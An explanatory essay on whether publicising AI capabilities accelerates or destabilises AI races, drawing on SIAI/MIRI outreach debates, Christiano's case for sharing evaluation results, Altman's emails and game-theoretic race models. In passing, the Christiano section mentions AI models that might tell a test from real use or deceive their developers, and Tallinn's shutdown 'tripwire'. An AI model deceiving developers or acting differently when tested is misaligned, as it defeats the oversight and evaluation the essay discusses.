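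But when Karnofsky asked whether SIAI should work on tools or awareness, Tallinn said "Clearly tools are more valuable than awareness." One tool he had in mind was a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AGI down if it started behaving abnormally. Karnofsky replied that the question was whether this team could build such tools at that time. He compared the attempt to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at a double-digit percentage and thought that doing nothing would be much worse than starting too early.

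Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the danger well enough to choose tools. He said that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that the actions they thought would defuse it were the ones most likely to set it off.

Raising awareness and building tools are hard to rank separately, because awareness can bring in the people and money to build the tools. SIAI first brought the problem to Tallinn's attention, and he became a donor. Arguments about the risk persuaded him, so his case supports publicising those arguments, but it gives no reason to show off a capable system.

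### Warning the people who build AI

Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog in *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2012), proposed that SIAI warn a few highly competent researchers whose work mattered for AGI. SIAI would talk to them and write introductory papers, short primers and a scholarly wiki for them. He suggested Legg, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum and the neuroscientist Henry Markram. Legg already considered AI the greatest risk of the century.

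SIAI was also studying scientists who had changed course because they feared the consequences of their research. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, before the war ended. The biochemist Paul Berg joined a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which splices together genetic material from different sources, while the dangers were still unknown. These cases suggest different hopes for outreach. The Manhattan Project finished the bomb without Rotblat, while Berg's moratorium could slow the research because other scientists observed it too.

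Muehlhauser's example of success was Looks, whom he called "now quite safety conscious" and a supporter of SIAI. One commenter asked whether Looks had done anything to make his team's work less dangerous. Another said Looks had told him in January that he was merely aware of SIAI, and questioned whether Looks really led an AGI team at Google. Muehlhauser answered both with a link to an update, and his sentence about Looks survives only in commenters' quotations. Nobody in the discussion named anything that Looks had changed. Looks's remark in Oxford shows that someone building AI could praise Yudkowsky in public, but it is not evidence that he built anything differently as a result.

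Other commenters disagreed about whom SIAI should try to persuade. One supported the plan because Google seemed much more likely than SIAI to develop powerful AI. Another thought SIAI should start with the few researchers most sympathetic to it, who could correct its position and advise it on persuading the others. A harsher critic warned that SIAI could make safety look like a subject for cranks if it approached experts with arguments they found sloppy. Someone also suggested appealing directly to public opinion, and another commenter replied that public hostility might drive the research underground.

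Warning people who already build AI is one of the safer kinds of publicity. They already know that AGI might be powerful, so the warning is unlikely to attract them to the field. But it helps only if it changes what they do. In *MIRI strategy*, a LessWrong discussion from about 2013, an AGI researcher said that most of his colleagues now accepted that intelligence did not guarantee morality and that a self-modifying AGI could be dangerous. They disagreed with MIRI about how likely the danger was, and MIRI had not persuaded them to change their behaviour. He wanted a technical argument for the Scary Idea before any pamphlets for the public. He also complained that MIRI had not engaged with other researchers' safety proposals. When someone pointed him to MIRI's survey of those proposals, he was glad it existed but disappointed that MIRI had not publicised it more.

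The discussion had begun with a request for such a pamphlet. The person who asked for it argued that a mathematical discovery might bring AI closer, whereas persuading one more person of the danger would do good, and that a single document could reach a million people. Muehlhauser answered that MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet and "it accomplished nothing". He guessed that a pamphlet about self-improving AI would need a hundred times as many copies as one about wells in Africa to get the same number of people to do something useful. Yudkowsky's early appeals had also attracted people interested in future technology, but few of them could follow the arguments. Others objected that one failed pamphlet proved little and that MIRI had become more capable since then.

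### Whether talking about a race could start one

In December 2013, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, wanted to encourage international cooperation on AI, but a friend warned him that if the idea of an AI arms race became too widely known, governments might start one earlier. In his essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Tomasik quoted Chalmers's account of West Point in support of this worry, but he guessed that the risk was small and gave five reasons.

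Tomasik thought the idea of super-powerful AI was hard to contain because governments and filmgoers already knew about it. Governments also needed to know what technology they were dealing with before they could design restrictions and ways to verify them. Starting decades ahead would give them time to negotiate and less reason to panic, and a country would lose little by waiting while most AI research was public. Tomasik had never heard anyone except his friend criticise analysts for discussing military arms races in public, though he admitted that others who agreed with his friend might be keeping quiet. He also argued that a specific account of a race gives people a much clearer reason to cooperate than a general appeal for harmony.

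The argument about films is weaker than it looks, because a film can make an idea familiar without making it credible. A respected expert who warns about the same idea adds that credibility. Around 2017 another LessWrong user suggested that the association with *The Terminator* might be protective because it made AGI seem laughable. If the public came to see AGI as something that would let its first builder take over the world, a race might start sooner.

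The argument about negotiating early is stronger, but it weakens as AGI seems closer, because governments become more afraid of losing by waiting and have less time to reach an agreement. It was a good reason to speak publicly in 2013, when Tomasik could assume that a short delay would put a country at little disadvantage. Tomasik's reasons mostly support publicising the risk of a race. Only designing restrictions requires detailed knowledge of capabilities, and experts could give officials that knowledge in private.

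One reader of the LessWrong version asked whether Tomasik had published an idea whose main open question was whether to discuss it publicly. Another defended him, saying that a forum post was hardly a campaign aimed at governments. Tomasik said he had first consulted people in two private conversations, and the general view was that sharing the idea on LessWrong would do more good than harm. He wanted a careful consensus before anyone took it to governments. He also wrote in the essay that people could still promote international cooperation for other reasons if discussing arms races proved too dangerous.

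The user who worried in 2017 got a blunter answer from a critic, who said that wider awareness would help safety research more directly than it would affect an arms race, that campaigners were mostly spreading awareness of AI's risks rather than its capabilities, and that informed governments might cooperate instead of racing. The worried side replied that the atomic scientists' warnings had not prevented a nuclear arms race. It also suggested educating AGI researchers but not the general public, which was close to Muehlhauser's plan. The critic's distinction between risk and capability is hard to maintain, since a government that believes the warning will also believe that AI is powerful.

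### Showing the public what AI can do

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has since defended publicising capabilities themselves, in a discussion of the AI Village, a project that lets the public watch AI agents at work. He accepted that researchers at the big companies might use such information to speed up what he called a blind race towards doom. But his main remaining hope was that people outside the companies would "wake up" in time. He thought they would then see that nobody understands these systems well, that a few executives and heads of state control them, and that ending the race would help with both problems.

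He tested his view by asking whether he should try to suppress information about how capable AI is becoming, or urge the companies to keep quiet about it, if telling the public does harm. He thought he should not. Secrecy would keep everyone else ignorant while the companies still had the information, which is a good argument for publishing what they already know.

A critic replied that the reversal missed part of the problem, because finding out what AI can do may require a new test. If a company can easily repeat that test, its engineers can improve their systems by working to raise the score. Another participant suggested judging a demonstration by whether it gives companies information they do not already have. On that view, demonstrating a familiar ability is fairly safe, but a convenient new test of a poorly understood ability may help developers as much as it warns the public.

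Kokotajlo's argument also depends on the public drawing the conclusions he expects and acting on them before the companies go much further. He called this "a leap of faith in humanity" and agreed that his faith might be misplaced.

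## The view that publicity changes little, or discourages rivals

Kokotajlo accepted that publicising capabilities might speed up AI companies, but thought it was worth doing anyway. Others think it speeds them up very little, because developers already move about as fast as their money, staff and chips allow. A few think a well-chosen release can slow newcomers down by convincing investors that newcomers have little left to win.

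Sam Altman held an early version of this view. In May 2015, months before they co-founded OpenAI, he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints court documents, includes the email in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman used the belief that others would go ahead regardless as a reason to start a laboratory, which is a much bigger step than publishing a test result.

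### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

In 2023, Paul Christiano made the most detailed argument for this view on safety grounds. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team (now the independent organisation METR) tested whether AI models could do dangerous things on their own. The team asked him to explain why he wanted it to publish more of what it learnt. He said he was speaking only for himself and that his argument was incomplete.

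He was mainly concerned with language model agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task. AutoGPT was a well-known early example. He wanted the team to share its tasks and testing methods, results for particular agents, and detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly. He would also share small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results. He did not list model weights or recipes for training larger models.

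Christiano thought ignorance about capabilities was dangerous in itself. A company that underestimates its model may protect it poorly against theft, or wrongly assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments also tend to react to dangerous capabilities, so they need to know about them. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

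He accepted that the same information could attract investment and help researchers improve their systems, but he expected this effect to be modest. People who wanted to scale up AI were already pushing so hard that they were running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so extra enthusiasm would add less and less. They also knew their own models well, so published results would mostly inform outsiders. He thought researchers would soon find many of the ideas anyway. Within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, several people had independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

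Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the costs. But if published results mostly inform people who don't work with the models, those people include the investors who decide how much money developers get. Christiano thought that most of the acceleration would come through interest and investment rather than better research.

### Whether delay stores up a larger jump

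Christiano was also fairly relaxed about speeding up agents in particular. An agent built from readable steps is easier to supervise than a single large model that does everything internally. Better agents would also let developers reach a given level of ability with smaller models, which he thought were less likely to deceive their developers.

He also argued that improving agents earlier would slow later progress by using up the easy gains. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, easy gains would accumulate unused, which safety researchers call an "overhang", and a later rush of money could turn them into a sudden jump in ability.

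He guessed that speeding AI up by one day in this way would give back half a day later on, though he thought anything from nothing to 0.9 of a day was reasonable. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers would have more realistic failures to study. On these guesses, the half day regained is worth as much as the day lost, so the acceleration does neither good nor harm. If nothing comes back, a whole day is lost, and if 0.9 of a day comes back, the net gain is worth 0.8 of a day now. He thought later days might be worth even more for policy work.

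This argument works only for neglected kinds of progress. As Christiano noted, speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI one day closer, so the average amount of time given back must be zero. He thought it was above zero for software and well below zero for computer hardware. An agent test that leads a few programmers to write better agents might therefore give back some of the lost time, but a spectacular launch that brings money into the whole industry, including chip factories, might not.

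He illustrated the idea with an imaginary history in which humanity trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and worse computers. He thought this would have made the world safer, because further progress would have been expensive and easier to regulate. But he thought general acceleration in 2023 was probably harmful, because society had begun to adapt to AI and needed the time. He strongly discouraged trying to improve safety by speeding up the development of agents.

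### Objections to Christiano

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good but disagreed that better agents would be safer. He expected companies to train agents end to end by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task and leaves it to find its own methods. He thought the resulting agents would be hard to inspect. Christiano expected such training to make only a marginal difference, and thought progress would mostly come from models imitating the steps of human reasoning.

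Habryka was closer to being right about training. Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to make models reason and act as agents. These models still write out much of their reasoning, as Christiano expected, though one participant in the discussion thought the reasoning of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models was already becoming strange. This weakens the claim that faster progress on agents is safe. It weakens the case for publishing test results much less, since Christiano said that case could stand without that claim.

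Another reader doubted that early investment would slow later progress. They argued that people who work on agents now will know how to build better ones when stronger models arrive, which could make the later jump larger. Someone else pointed out that using up an overhang is wise only if the next jump in ability does not cause a catastrophe.

Another person worried that companies would compete for the best score on the evaluations team's tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score that any model achieved on each task. The public would learn what AI could do, but no company could use the results to advertise itself as the leader. This would remove some of the reward for winning, but the results could still give engineers the technical help that Kokotajlo's critic worried about.

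The most useful objection was that the danger of a test depends on what people would have done anyway. If hobbyists are about to give an agent a harmful goal, testing something similar first under controlled conditions adds little danger. Building a much better version that nobody else would have tried could add more. The commenter who drew this distinction added that "they would do it anyway" can become self-fulfilling. Several laboratories might each build a system only because each expects the others to, and they could then prevent this only by all agreeing to stop.

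Christiano believed that most safety researchers agreed with him about sharing. A team at the funder Open Philanthropy later asked 47 fairly senior people about its plan to pay for better measurements of language models, and 25 of the 30 who replied were positive. The team had chosen whom to ask, and more than a third did not reply, but the result suggests that by then many people in the field thought better measurement was worth doing even if it sped up AI development somewhat.

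### Whether rivals race regardless

Kokotajlo once feared that announcing milestones on the way to AGI would make rivals race harder. By 2025, when he argued against training AGI in secret, he thought rivals would be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing even if the American public did not. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

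These are separate claims. A government with good spies might learn about a secret breakthrough and then speed up. Secrecy would have failed, but that government would not already have been racing as hard as it could. Publishing the breakthrough would make little difference to that government, but it could still help rivals without spies.

One reader asked Kokotajlo about these other rivals, since American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their most important internal measurements, let employees describe how they used AI internally, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to models still in internal use. The reader expected this to help other American companies and developers of open models a great deal. They would learn which research directions worked, find it easier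 to raise very large investments, and be able to train their own models on the better model's outputs.

Another participant replied that investors and people in the industry basically knew what was happening already, while the public, without a credible source, could dismiss it as hype. He thought the main question was whether American companies would spend more on safety if their rivals were further behind. The first reader partly agreed. He added that less secrecy might reduce investment, since companies would gain less from paying for discoveries that others could copy, but he didn't put much trust in such an intricate argument.

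So the exchange left the size of the speed-up unsettled. Researchers have used formal models of races to study a separate question, whether companies cut safety work when they know a rival is close.

### Altman's email to the board

Altman made a more direct argument about discouraging rivals in an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. He wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before "Stability or someone else" did. Stability AI was the company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. Altman wrote that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models", and he expected it to make raising money harder for newcomers. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and the programmer Willison (2026) quotes the passage on his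 blog.

Giving a model away can deter newcomers even when demonstrating it alone would attract them. A demonstration shows investors that the technology works, but few customers will pay a start-up for something they can get for nothing. Suppose a start-up needs $100 million and has a 10% chance of earning $1.5 billion. Its expected earnings are $150 million, so an investor might back it. If a rival's demonstration raises that chance to 20%, the expected earnings double to $300 million. But if the rival also gives the model away, and this cuts the possible earnings to $400 million, the expected earnings fall to $80 million. That is less than the start-up needs, so the investor stays out.

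OpenAI did not release the model Altman described. It launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a service running on its own computers, and kept the weights. Willison records that when someone asked Altman in early 2025 about releasing weights, he said OpenAI was discussing it and that he thought the company had "been on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the top priority. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2 in 2019. By then, several other companies were giving away models far better than GPT-3.

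Altman's prediction was therefore never tested in the form he proposed. The closest test came in February 2023, when Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA models. The weights leaked within days, yet investors still financed new developers that year, such as the French company Mistral. More start-ups might have found funding without LLaMA, but free models clearly did not keep all new competitors out.

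The email is good evidence that Altman, OpenAI's leader, saw a release as a way to hold back competitors, but weaker evidence that this would have made AI safer. Fewer laboratories might mean less pressure to hurry, but OpenAI would also have gained commercially, and Altman was trying to persuade a board that was supposed to put its mission before profit.

Other messages from the same autumn also concern rivals. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as worrying that the company was not going far enough with open source "to really hurt stability". Altman thought OpenAI could now ask new investors for a soft promise not to back competitors. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, planned to demonstrate a model to the businessman Patrick Collison and ask if he would invest on that condition. A private demonstration could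 raise money for OpenAI and keep that money from competitors without informing the public.

### How fast developers can go

Even labs that are moving as fast as they can could move faster with more resources, which publicity can help them get. According to OpenAI, its researchers realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power to build AGI. Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins* reprints a December 2018 exchange in which Musk told Altman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google and DeepMind, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Altman replied that they had a credible path to enough capital but were not executing nearly fast enough.

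OpenAI's founders understood that publicity could help. Before the launch, Musk objected to announcing $100 million in funding because it would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Fortune (2024) reports that he proposed announcing $1 billion, although the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and just over $90 million from other donors. According to TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

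Microsoft's money was not guaranteed either. In July 2022 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained that the company's AI business would lose $4 billion the following year while OpenAI held all the intellectual property. Internal Tech Emails' *OpenAI x Microsoft* shows that he still wanted to spend the money, but only if Microsoft gained more control. Musk's lawyers claimed in a filing quoted by Heath that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion. If so, OpenAI's budget depended on attracting customers.

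Extra money does not always speed up development immediately. Fortune (2023) reports that by mid-2023 a shortage of chips was making OpenAI's services slower and less reliable, and that Altman said the shortage was holding back new features. More enthusiasm could not have produced more chips within a month. This supports Christiano's view over a period of months, but over several years high demand gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories.

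Musk said in July 2026 that founding OpenAI to offset Google's dominance, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had accelerated the race he hoped to slow (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). He runs a competitor, and a jury had rejected his lawsuit against OpenAI two months earlier (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Founding a laboratory also does much more than generate publicity. But if he is right, the companies already working on AI in 2015 were not going as fast as they could.

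### What would refute the view

If rivals race with or without publicity, a developer's budget, hiring plans and research schedule should change little after a competitor's demonstration. Dated internal plans could refute this for a particular developer if they showed that it raised more money or moved staff and chips to AGI work because of the demonstration.

The 2022 messages come close to such evidence. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, objected to rushing a model out within a couple of weeks "at any cost" because the company had heard that Stability was releasing a similar one. Someone was evidently considering a rushed release. Forbes reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that OpenAI had shelved its chatbot that autumn but reversed that decision in November, after its alternatives failed to catch on internally and as tools like Stable Diffusion drew people into AI.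 A rival's success seems to have helped bring about the launch of ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that publicity changes nothing, but it shows a change in what OpenAI released and when, and the company's underlying research may have continued at the same pace.

Kokotajlo was writing in 2025 about companies much richer than OpenAI was in 2022, so OpenAI's behaviour then cannot refute him. He would be wrong if a leading company had spare money or chips in 2025 and committed them to AGI only after a rival's announcement.

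## Whether knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

A developer that is already working as fast as it can may still respond to a rival's demonstration by cutting safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of that choice. To their surprise, teams usually took bigger risks when they knew more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and found that openness is often safer than secrecy.

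Both models concern how much safety a developer gives up in order to win. They don't cover the speed of development, so a race that ended five years earlier would look the same in them.

### The 2013 model

Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The team then chooses how much safety to keep, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability plus the safety it skips, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team kept safety *s*, the AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

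A large *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. If *µ* is 2, the best possible team leads the worst by twice as much as a team can gain by skipping all safety precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with no enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can come from hatred, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that it is also high when losing the race would badly damage a country's security.

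Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by *d*. The leader keeps safety *s*. If the trailing team lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. To overtake, it has to keep slightly less safety than *s* − *d*, so winning is worth almost *s* − *d* to it. It is indifferent between losing and overtaking when

*s* − *d* = (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* = *d*/*e*.

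If the leader kept more safety than *d*/*e*, the trailing team would overtake it. Keeping less would add needless risk, because the trailing team would already prefer to lose. The leader therefore keeps exactly *d*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*, which matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader keeps safety of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The trailing team can expect 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it loses and at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the lead is 0.4, the leader keeps safety of 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the chance of disaster is zero.

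When the lead is 0.1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the trailing team's is 0.1. If both teams maintained full safety, the leader would still win and get 1, while the trailing team would get 0.5. But the trailing team could then cut its safety by just over a tenth, win the race and raise its expected payoff to almost 0.9. Both teams would therefore gain from a safety agreement only if someone could enforce it.

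### Why knowledge raised the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared situations in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team knows only its own, and all capabilities are public. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to the first, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

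| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing has little reason to take risks. In the first row, such a team has a 50% chance of winning. Skipping a tenth of its safety raises that chance by only five percentage points, a gain worth 0.05 to the team. It also makes the team's AI ten percentage points more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where the team wins, an expected loss of 0.05. The gain and loss cancel out, so the team stays safe.

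A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is more careful if it is strong. Disasters therefore happen mostly when both teams are weak, since a strong, careful team would otherwise win. When capabilities are public, a strong team will also take risks if its rival is close behind. Two teams are more often close in capability than both weak, and the ratio between these chances grows as the range of capability, *µ*, widens. When *µ* is large, doubling it roughly halves the chance that the teams are dangerously close, but cuts the chance that both are weak to a quarter.

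Armstrong and colleagues summed this up by saying that danger increases with knowledge, although they noted an exception when enmity and *µ* are both low. In the last row of the table, which is an example of this exception, even the most capable team possible skips a third of its safety precautions if it knows nothing about its rival. When capabilities are public knowledge, the leader takes full precautions in the quarter of races where its lead is at least 0.5.

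A laboratory that stages a demonstration usually has at least a rough idea of its own capability, so the last two columns are the relevant ones for publicity. Public knowledge raises the chance of disaster by nine percentage points in the first row and four in the second, but lowers it by 14 in the last. The model's most striking result, that total ignorance is safest, is therefore of little use to a laboratory deciding whether to demonstrate its work.

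### Decisiveness

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager thought this was unrealistic because research involves luck. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Enrico Fermi, who was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons. Soviet scientists, who were behind in the nuclear race, had already made the same discovery but failed to apply it.

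Their model has two states and a number *m*, called "decisiveness", which measures how reliably the state with the higher score wins. A state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *k*)). If *m* is 0, each state wins half the time. If *m* is 6, a state wins about 65% of the time with a lead of 0.1 and 95% of the time with a lead of 0.5. If *m* is 20, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 88% of the time. The 2013 model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

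Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when a technology is new and researchers have to search widely for something that works, and high when the technology builds on an existing one. By that reasoning, a developer who thinks AGI only requires more computing power for known methods will see the race as more decisive than one who thinks an important idea is still missing.

Luck makes close races much safer. Suppose two states know that they are exactly level, and each keeps safety *s*. If one state skips a small extra amount of safety, *x*, its chance of winning rises by *m* × *x*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it, but the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by *x*/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*m* × *e*), so both states keep this much safety, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With an enmity (*e*) of 0.9, they keep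 complete safety when *m* is 2. The chance of disaster is 56% when *m* is 5 and 89% when *m* is 20, compared with 100% in the 2013 model.

A wide lead becomes slightly less safe, because the weaker state can win by luck. With the same enmity, an *m* of 5 and a lead of 1, the leader maintains full safety, but the weaker state maintains only about a third of full safety and wins about 16% of the time. The overall chance of disaster is about 10%, compared with zero in the 2013 model.

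Revealing capabilities therefore has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their safety steeply. To see which effect is larger, Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44. The race was more dangerous with private knowledge when *m* was below 6, and with public knowledge when *m* was above 6. When *m* was close to 0, nobody took risks in either case.

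The ranking changes because states with public knowledge react more strongly when luck matters more. Two states that know they are evenly matched cut safety because a tiny advantage might decide the race, so they have much less reason to do this once luck plays a larger part. A weak state with private knowledge doesn't know how strong its rival is, but on average it is well behind. A slightly larger role for luck hardly changes its chance of winning, so it raises its safety more slowly.

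An *m* of 6 is already quite decisive, since a state that skipped half its safety would beat an equally capable but fully careful rival 95% of the time. When decisiveness is unlimited, private and public knowledge become equally dangerous again. The 2013 formulas give 49% for both in the third row of the table, which uses the same enmity and *µ* as the simulation. So in this example, public knowledge is the worst case when decisiveness is high but not unlimited.

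Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify, and they infer it from how confidently people talk about future progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, scientists had narrowed the range enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and the government greatly increased its spending.

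A demonstration could have a similar effect by showing developers which approach works. It would then both reveal who was ahead and make the race more decisive, and the second effect could be more dangerous than the first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium. In this model, the less certain it is that superintelligence is possible, the less likely a country is to win by racing, so a convincing demonstration would make racing more attractive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase the danger.

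### Wide gaps and close races

How a demonstration affects safety depends on what people believed beforehand. In the 2013 model with an enmity of 0.5, if both teams believe the lead is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 20%. If the trailing team then gives a demonstration that shows it is only 0.1 behind, the leader cuts its safety and the chance rises to 80%. If both teams had instead believed the lead was 0.1 and the leader had shown that it was 0.4, the chance would have fallen from 80% to 20%.

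So in the model, a demonstration makes the race safer if it reveals that the leader is further ahead than people think, and more dangerous if it reveals that a follower has almost caught up. The leader may want to give one to discourage rivals, and the follower may want to show customers and investors that it can compete.

The public cases in both models assume that each side knows the other's capability, but a demonstration usually reveals only one side's. A follower who watches the leader's demonstration may learn that it is far behind. The leader does not learn this and may keep cutting safety in case its rival is close. Two developers exchanging information would come closer to what the models assume than one developer giving a public demonstration.

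A wide gap may also be less reassuring when rivals are very hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the states are only moderately adversarial, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Telling a bitter enemy that it is far behind could therefore be dangerous, a possibility the simple formula *d*/*e* does not capture.

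### New teams, money and methods

Both models fix the number of competitors before the race starts, but one of the main fears about publicity is that it will attract more. The 2013 formulas give some idea of the effect of extra competitors. With an enmity of 1, a *µ* of 2 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. Revealing the capabilities of the original two teams added only nine percentage points. In this example, a demonstration that attracted three new teams would do much more harm by enlarging the race than by informing the existing rival.

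This assumes that the newcomers are as likely to be strong as the original teams. A start-up that stayed far behind would add no danger, because only the gap between the best two teams matters when capabilities are public. When teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win. Later models mostly have two players, so they cannot show the effect of adding teams. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two players, though it acknowledges in its limitations section that private companies and smaller states may also take part in the AGI race.

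Emery-Xu and colleagues also leave out investors. They assume that each state divides a fixed budget between performance and safety. A demonstration that brought in money would change the capabilities themselves. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, an investment that added 0.3 to the trailing team's capability would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. The same investment in the leader would reduce it to zero.

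A demonstration that taught rivals the method would narrow the gap in the same way, even if everyone already knew who was ahead. This is a reason to reveal results but keep methods secret. It applies mainly to a leader, since publishing a trailing team's method may not help anyone overtake the leader.

Governments could join the race, as some people feared early on, but they could also enforce the agreement that the two teams in the 2013 model cannot make themselves. With a lead of 0.1, compulsory safety would reduce the chance of disaster from 80% to zero and leave both teams better off. Neither model includes anyone who could impose safety, so neither can show the main benefit that supporters of public warnings hope for.

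### Boasting

Both models assume that public information is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show what can happen when it is false. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capability might have prevented a dangerous race.

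Their own figures cast some doubt on this. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Knowing that it was far ahead should have made it compete less. The missile race was also largely about having more missiles, while the model is about being first to develop a technology.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American reaction to Sputnik as an example of a close race with public knowledge. The United States gave its delayed satellite project a higher priority and launched a satellite within four months. This fits the idea that a close rival's success causes alarm, but they describe a faster project and do not measure how much safety the United States gave up. Their historical examples are more useful as illustrations of the model than as tests of it. In their forum summary, they caution against relying too much on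 any one model, including their own.

### When rivals can watch each other slow down

The developers in these models choose their safety once, so they cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Every advance brings profit but raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would like to stop if the other does too.

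If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

Better monitoring does not always help, because each firm would prefer to stop second. When news travels faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms trust each other's rationality only moderately, better monitoring can at first remove the possibility of stopping early, but restores it once news travels fast enough. They also find that when trust is low, the firms always race to disaster.

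In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and more likely the further ahead it gets. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can hold back. In between, either outcome is possible.

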